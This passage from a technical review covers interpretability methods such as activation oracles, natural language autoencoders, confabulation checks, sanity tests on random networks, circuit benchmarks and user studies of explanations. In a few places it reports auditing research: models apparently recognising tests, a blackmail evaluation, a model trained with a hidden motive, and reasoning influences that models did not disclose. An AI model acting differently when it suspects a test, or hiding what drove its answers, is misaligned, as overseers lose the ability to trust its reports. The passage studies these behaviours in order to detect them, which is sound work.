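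The models had learned useful facts about behaviour but showed no sign of introspection. Both models are small, and Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Training models to explain themselves freely worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour, but misled stronger ones with confident statements that were often wrong.

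Another approach is to introduce a known influence on a model's output and test whether the model reports it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts thoughts into a model's reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. These thoughts affected the outputs, but the models didn't report their influence.

An experimenter can also add a concept to the model's activations by steering, then ask the model what it notices. The conversation doesn't mention the concept, so the model can't get it from the text. Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes report the concept, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). But steering towards "rabbit" also makes the model more likely to say "rabbit", so naming the concept is weak evidence by itself that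 the model noticed it. The evidence would be stronger if the model first reported that something unusual was happening.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives an activation in place of a token, along with a question such as "What language is this text in?"

The oracle's training examples need known answers. To create an example, researchers can instruct the target model to do something, such as talk about quantum mechanics, and save activations from the conversation that follows. They then train the oracle to answer questions about the model's behaviour from those activations. Many oracles first learn a simpler task, such as reproducing the words that came just before an activation.

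An oracle that answers questions about a model can be trained only on things researchers already know how to label. It can also guess an answer from the question alone, such as "yes" when an investigator asks whether a model represents its user as Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10%. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

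### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a describer that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has to squeeze the activation through a short piece of English instead of a list of features. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model:

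1. The describer (the "activation verbalizer") receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs an estimate of the activation, R(z).

Training makes the estimate as close as possible to the original:

> loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a smaller error.

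The loss does not require readable English, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Without this step, the describer produced nonsense. A second penalty keeps its descriptions from becoming too different from ordinary language.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

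> 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Scores typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Replies in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" was not the trigger.

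The same thing happened in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language long before the reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a non-native English speaker.

This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, and they found one. Some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model could learn from these to look for small signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that person's language. The discovery supports the explanation well, although retraining the model without the faulty examples would be the most direct test.

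NLAs can also point to something the model doesn't write. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Steering towards or away from test recognition moved these rates in the expected direction. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer cases than Claude's written reasoning, probably because the researchers described only 50 tokens of each long response.

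### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description reflects something the model uses by editing a description and turning it back into an activation. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

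Since the edit added the word "mouse", it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

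### Confabulation

The description of the couplet also contained the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A specific, false claim in a verbal explanation is called a confabulation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detect confabulations by having another model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. For a passage about Korean history, a description might correctly give the topic but name a book that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes are right more often than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. These findings all concern claims about the text,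 and the source text can't be used to check a claim about the model itself, such as "the model suspects a test".

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. In one example, the singer's real name in the text was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the names in the description were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

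These figures probably overstate how much of the descriptions is false. For example, if a model is preparing to write "rabbit" and the prompt contains no rabbit, a correct description of that plan would count as unsupported. The descriptions were also useful enough that another model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

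Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a describer might write "King Jungjong" for every passage about the Korean court, whether or not he appears in it. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it would learn to associate the name with Korean court history and rebuild the activation accurately, and the description would score well even when it was false.

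Anthropic's researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This barely lowered the reconstruction score, so the information isn't in unusual wording. But a French translation would still contain "King Jungjong", so this test can't detect that error. A useful comparison is a reconstructor trained separately from the describer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both this kind and the kind trained together with the describer.

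A true description can also fail to improve reconstruction. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which still average to zero. Any guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2, with or without the description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy could have come from (1, 0) or (0, 1), the description now helps by ruling out the second. In their tests, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting how much confabulation grew.

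### Do the descriptions help an investigator?

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent transcripts of unexpected behaviour and asked it to predict whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, an NLA description explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

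NLAs did better in a test where Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive. Investigating agents without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive is easier to spot because it adds a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min".

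They also question how much the NLA contributed to the Russian case, because Claude Opus could guess the fault in the training data from a description of the behaviour alone. That is a fair challenge, but the people who wrote the description already knew the answer, and a guess doesn't show where to look. The NLA showed that the model represented Russian before the word "vodka", which no one could tell from the transcript alone.

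### Descriptions of speech

The best-known describers were all built for text models, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained one for a speech encoder. The existing method wouldn't transfer easily, because an NLA's describer starts as a copy of the target model, but HuBERT can't produce text and Whisper's decoder produces only transcripts and translations. Researchers would have to connect the encoder to a separate language model and first teach that model to describe sound. Automatic captions would be poor training examples if they miss individual speech sounds, as they did when used to label sparse autoencoder features.

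Confabulations would also be harder to catch, because a transcript can show that a name was invented but not whether a speaker sounds doubtful. As with attribution graphs, it is more practical to start with the language half of an audio-language model.

It is easy to ask an audio-language model to explain its output, but its answer is only a hypothesis. DeSTA's failure to recognise spoken questions showed that a model's answers can leave out a cue that its activations contain. A model can also say it based a conclusion on the voice when it actually used the words. If it labels a caller angry "because of the raised voice", the user can give it the transcript alone, then a recording of the same words in a calm voice. If the label is "angry" every time, the model didn't need the raised voice to reach it.

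## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose a call centre's speech model labels a caller angry, and an investigator concludes that the caller's raised pitch was the reason. The conclusion might come from a heat map, a probe, a patch or the model's own account. The same procedure can test it in every case:

1. **State a rival explanation.** The model may have responded to loudness, or to the word "refund".
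2. **Run the method where it should find nothing.** A copy of the model with random weights has learned nothing about anger. If the method explains that copy's outputs just as convincingly, its explanation of the real model is worth little.
3. **Predict an experiment that nobody has run yet.** If pitch is the reason, lowering it should remove the label, while turning down the volume should not.
4. **Repeat the work with new random seeds and new callers.**
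5. **Report the uncertainty.** If lowering the pitch removes the label in 9 of 10 recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

Many methods fail when they are tested on a random network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Some other methods gave almost the same map, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. Passing this test shows that a map depends on what the model learned, but the map could still be wrong.

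*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem affects the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. A scan contains thousands of measurements, and if researchers test each one separately, some will look like responses by chance.

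Explanation methods produce false findings on random neural networks for several reasons. A probe can succeed because random layers preserve much of the input, as they do in an untrained copy of a speech model. Some causal methods can also fail because they look for a mapping between a network's states and the steps of a proposed algorithm, and a flexible enough mapping can perform those steps itself.

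To measure how much of a result comes from training, Méloux and colleagues run the same method on many randomised copies of the model and calculate

> p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. In a test on the language model BERT, probes at every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than by guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

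A third experiment used a probe to predict the coordinates of places from how the small model Pythia-160m represents their names. The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the real model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So this model's layers add some geographical structure, but much of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

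The paper goes too far when it says that with fully random weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". A threshold of 0.05 still lets through about one false finding in every 20 tests, so someone who tests 32 layers separately should expect 1.6 false findings, the same problem as in the salmon study. The report of the result therefore needs to include the number of tests.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

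The broader proposal in *The Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as an estimate. An investigator declares which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then

> error(e) = average over questions q of the distance between the model's answer to q and the answer e predicts

For the chatbot that named Chicago, a question might be how the logit difference changes if we replace this head's output. If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, the investigator was looking for the wrong kind of explanation. If several explanations do equally well, the investigator should report all of them.

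Some may object that the field needs better methods, not statistics, but Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers invented case by case. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest explanations rather than test them. Their framework requires researchers to disclose their choice of questions, so readers can object to it, but can't prevent them from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation.

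### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

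In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where every word got new random numbers each time it appeared, so the test wasn't simply too easy. In the random models, each word kept the same embedding, which was enough to produce features that were easy to describe.

However, features from random models were mostly active on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A score that is equally high for "active on the word *rice*" and "active on descriptions of a meal" doesn't reflect this difference.

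Heap and colleagues cite earlier work with a different result, in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, and an autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly. Their result is best read as evidence against the scores rather than against every feature.

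In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Some versions had fixed random directions, and others had fixed random rules for when a feature is active. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On editing facts, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

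However, part of each baseline autoencoder could still learn. In one version, every direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start, so a direction that began unrelated to a concept could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 means identical. The comparison shows that the usual scores don't distinguish a fully learned dictionary from a partly learned one. This is a serious problem, but less serious than if the features were meaningless.

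Repeating the training is another useful check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B twice, changing just the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared both times.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often use deletion tests, like those for SPES and LEAF-X, to judge whether one attribution is better than another, which randomisation can't show. These tests remove the highest-scoring parts of the input first. In the version here, the deletion score is the output's average probability as parts are removed, so lower is better. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher score is better.

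Here are some invented probabilities of "rice" after "She served the fish with white", as three different rankings remove words:

| Order of removal | Full text | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fish", "white", "served" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| "served", "white", "fish" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| "with", "fish", "white" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

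The last ranking scores best, although "with" has nothing to do with food. Deleting it leaves "She served the fish white", which doesn't call for a noun, so "rice" becomes unlikely regardless of the food served. A ranking can therefore get a good deletion score by disrupting the sentence's grammar. Insertion has the same problem from the start, since its first input is a single word. A half-blank spectrogram is just as unusual an input for a speech recogniser.

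Scoring "rice" against a foil such as "lice" helps, because broken grammar should lower both scores. Comparing the result with random removal orders and trying a second filler also help. Some researchers retrain the model on inputs with the same parts missing. Retraining makes the gaps familiar, but the result then describes the retrained model instead of the original.

### Models with a planted answer

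All these tests would be easier to judge if somebody knew the right explanation. Researchers can arrange this by planting one.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that make them up.

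For circuits, InterpBench provides small transformers that contain known mechanisms. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these transformers, along with four tasks in ordinary language models whose circuits researchers had already worked out. They replaced some connections in each known circuit with others to make many circuits of the same size. They then compared the usual faithfulness score with how often a circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts.

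The circuit that matched fewer answers sometimes got the better faithfulness score. When the researchers filled in the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, this happened in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Filling it in with zeros made the problem much worse on some tasks, raising the rate from 4.4% to 53.4% on one that involves comparing years. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the parts inside it unusual inputs, much as deleting words does for a whole model. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking of the two circuits reversed in 96.

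Their measure of the better circuit isn't neutral either, since it also fills in the rest of the model with values from other prompts. Some disagreement is natural because one measure compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only final answers. But the gaps were often too large to be near-ties. When zeros were used to fill in the rest of the model, the preferred circuit in the year task's misjudged pairs matched 25.5 percentage points fewer answers on average than the other circuit.

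If a method fails on a planted mechanism, that is strong evidence against it, but success is weaker evidence for it, because planted mechanisms are probably tidier than the ones ordinary training produces.

### Benchmarks for finding mechanisms

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on the same tasks and models. One track tests how well they find circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe four kinds of task for this track: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps a circuit, replaces everything else with activations from an altered prompt, and calculates

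> faithfulness = (circuit − nothing kept) / (whole model − nothing kept)

where each term is a logit difference. This is the recovery formula from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. The result can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

The benchmark repeats this for circuits of different sizes and summarises the results with two scores. CPR is roughly the average faithfulness, and higher is better. CMD is roughly the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. If half the sizes had a faithfulness of 0.5 and half had 1.5, CPR would be 1, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5.

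In the 2025 competition, several methods reached a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. That leaves little room for improvement in CMD on this task. CPR has no such limit. In September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a single ranking of a model's parts by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes.

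An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the whole model did. Such circuits may be useful for finding the parts that help the model, but they don't closely match its behaviour. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for this, and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuits include nearly everything.

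*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) reported a method that beats those circuits on CMD and on two new scores. One score measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit's own activations are replaced, and the other subtracts from that loss the damage the replacement does to unrelated tasks. CMD and the new scores are more relevant than CPR for explaining an output, because an explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

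Even the removal test can mislead when a model has backups. In GPT-2's name circuit, the backup heads had a larger measured effect than the main ones (0.74 versus 0.14). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held other parts of the model at their original values to stop them from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect (1.16 versus 0.60).

*MIB*'s other track looks for variables inside activations, such as the country a city belongs to. There, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activations' ordinary dimensions.

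### When several explanations fit

A model with redundant parts can have several circuits that look correct. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. Suppose X is 1 if a prompt asks for the capital of Illinois and 0 otherwise. Two parts of the model, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs "Springfield" if either is 1.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary prompts | X = 0, but A forced on | X = 0, but B forced on |
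|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Always right | "Springfield" | No "Springfield" |
| B only | Always right | No "Springfield" | "Springfield" |
| A and B | Always right | "Springfield" | "Springfield" |
| *The real model* | – | "Springfield" | "Springfield" |

All three circuits work perfectly on ordinary prompts. Preferring the smallest one makes things worse, because it rules out the only complete explanation and leaves the other two tied. Forcing A and B on, one at a time, distinguishes the three circuits. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

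Even a small network can have tens of thousands of candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, which suggests that learning more tasks reduces the number of possible explanations. Still, the researchers found thousands of valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

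Circuits with different connections can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The two kinds of circuit had different connections, but each also worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate mechanisms and found that the tests could distinguish them.

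They also found that a common shortcut can hide such differences. Some evaluations keep all of a part's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, and this shortcut raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the three Springfield circuits is good enough for predicting the next output. Non-uniqueness matters much more to someone who wants to repair the model or tell a court what caused an answer.

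### A checklist for reviewers

For an explanation of a text model:

- Which output does it explain, compared with what alternative, and by which score?
- What rival explanation would produce the same evidence, and which experiment separates the two?
- How much of the result remains with random weights or, for a probe, with shuffled labels?
- Did the test use inputs or activations that the model would never normally receive? Does another filler give the same result?
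- Did the explanation correctly predict an intervention that played no part in finding it?
- Does removing the named parts change the output more than removing random parts of the same size? Does it leave other tasks intact?
- How many layers, heads or features did the investigator search before reporting this one?
- Does the result hold for new seeds and prompts, and how wide is the margin of error?
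- What other explanations fit equally well?
- If the explanation is in words, has anyone checked its specific claims for confabulation?

For a speech model, a reviewer should also ask:

- **Speaker.** Do the test recordings come from people who were absent from the training data? Does the margin of error count speakers, or does it treat 12 clips of one person as 12 independent results?
- **Recording conditions.** Do the labels line up with a microphone, a room, a file format or the length of the pauses? What happens if the method gets only the pauses?
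- **Transcript leakage.** Could the words alone give the answer? A classifier that sees only the transcript will show this. The same sentences shouldn't appear in both the training and the test data.
- **Boundaries.** Does the highlighted word stay the same if its start and end move by 50 milliseconds?

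## What explanations do for the people who receive them

An explanation can be correct and still not help the person who gets it. Researchers measure the benefit in four main ways: whether people can predict what the model will do next, whether they catch its errors, whether people and the model together make better decisions than either does alone, and whether people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

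### Measuring the benefit

The prediction test is called counterfactual simulation. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the same model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Experimenters compare how well people predict such follow-up answers with and without the explanation. Explanations can make these predictions worse, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out.

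Decision accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, the model is right 75% of the time, and an explanation leads them to follow the model more often. Their accuracy rises, but they may be no better at spotting the model's mistakes. With a model that is right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy. A good study reports separately how often people agree with the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

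*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. In another review it cites, AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions brought no further gain.

### Explanations that persuade

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photos and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

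Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about students' results or adults' incomes. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, including the wrong ones, and had no measurable effect on accuracy.

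People also miss flaws in written reasoning. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read a model's reasoning about one moral situation, after deliberately adding errors to some of the samples. Readers reported an error 69.0% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, and 39.4% when a step was missing. When there was no error, they still reported one 15.5% of the time. Confident wording made them less likely to report errors but left their trust in the model about the same.

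The result for missing steps is worrying because unfaithful reasoning often leaves something out, such as the planted hint that determined an answer. A missing hint is probably even harder to notice because, unlike a missing step, it may leave no gap in the argument.

### Explanations that help people catch errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The last column averages people's accuracy over its right and wrong answers:

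| Shown with the chatbot's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants often found the wrong answers more believable. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Sources had this effect even though participants clicked on one only about a quarter of the time. All the sources were real and relevant, so a chatbot that cites fake or irrelevant ones may not bring the same benefit.

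People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Only three explanations had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so this evidence is weaker.

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work help people. The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about. People were more accurate than the AI on those 280, so the researchers left them to people and tried different kinds of help. Search results with quotations from web pages raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%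 without help). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached about 85% where the verdict was right, but was significantly lower than that of unaided people where it was wrong.

The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who were shown quotations. It got 91.3% right, more than either the AI or people alone. But once the pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate.

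Sources, quotations and visible contradictions give people something to check an answer against, whereas reasoning and verdicts mainly serve to persuade them that it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) fits this pattern, in that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

However, most of these studies tested explanations of why an answer should be believed, not of how the model reached it, so the results may not apply to attributions or circuits.

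Asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same model's reasoning in six formats. In the most popular format, which gave a plan followed by the steps to carry it out, people located only 57.1% of the planted errors, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. The popular format also led to more false alarms (19.2% versus 7.7%), but those percentages are consistent with five and two mistakes out of 26, so the difference could easily be chance.

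### Speech: many ratings, few tests

There is much less evidence about speech. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that explained deep-learning models of patients' voices. None had tested its explanations with clinicians, patients or other users. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) found user studies in three of 13 papers on detecting cognitive decline from speech. The user studies collected ratings of qualities such as clarity, usefulness and trust.

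Other studies have involved clinicians, but the numbers are small and the measures are similar:

- In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024), more explanation raised clinicians' trust but also made the system more complex to use.
- For *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated explanations of ten transcripts. They had already seen each patient's diagnosis, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations would help them reach it.
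- In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, two neurologists compared two kinds of explanation for 54 cases. One preferred the new kind in 53 cases and the other in 36.
- For *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), five neurologists could play each recording and score whether it supported the explanation. This catches invented symptoms, but a symptom can be real without having influenced the model.

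A better test would have clinicians diagnose patients from recordings, with either the model's label alone or the label and an explanation, and compare the results separately for cases where the model's label was right and where it was wrong. The closest evidence comes from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases from written records. A model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

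Research on explanations of synthetic-speech detectors has the same gap. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports how well 20 listeners thought explanations matched the audio, but the listeners had been told that every clip was fake. It is unclear whether anyone has measured if a detector's explanation helps people tell real voices from fake ones.

Such a test would need plenty of real voices. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Listeners' accuracy on fake clips had barely changed since 2021 (72.9% to 71.2%), but on real clips it had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. An explanation that made listeners more suspicious of everything would help them catch more fakes, but they would also misjudge more real clips. Müller's automatic detector was over 94.5% accurate, so on similar clips most people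 would do best to accept its label. An explanation would improve on that only if it helped them recognise the detector's rare mistakes.

Simpler kinds of help have also had little effect. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings and found that labels about a recording's origin had no overall effect on accuracy. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports only modest gains from training listeners to notice particular cues.

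It is also unclear whether anyone has run a controlled study of this kind for emotion recognition. A call centre could run one by giving supervisors correct and incorrect "angry" labels, with and without explanations, and checking which labels they overrule.

### Complete or usable

A faithful explanation is often too long to use. An attribution graph for a single token still has hundreds of nodes after pruning. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described even ordinary written reasoning as repetitive and hard to follow when it was long. Researchers disagree about what to give people instead.

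Some favour explanations written as simple stories. Marusich and colleagues describe a study in which a language model turned attribution scores into short narratives. People found the narratives more convincing than the scores alone in about nine out of ten cases, and often understood the model much better. But their decisions moved neither closer to the model's nor further away. So stories can help people understand a model, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weak.

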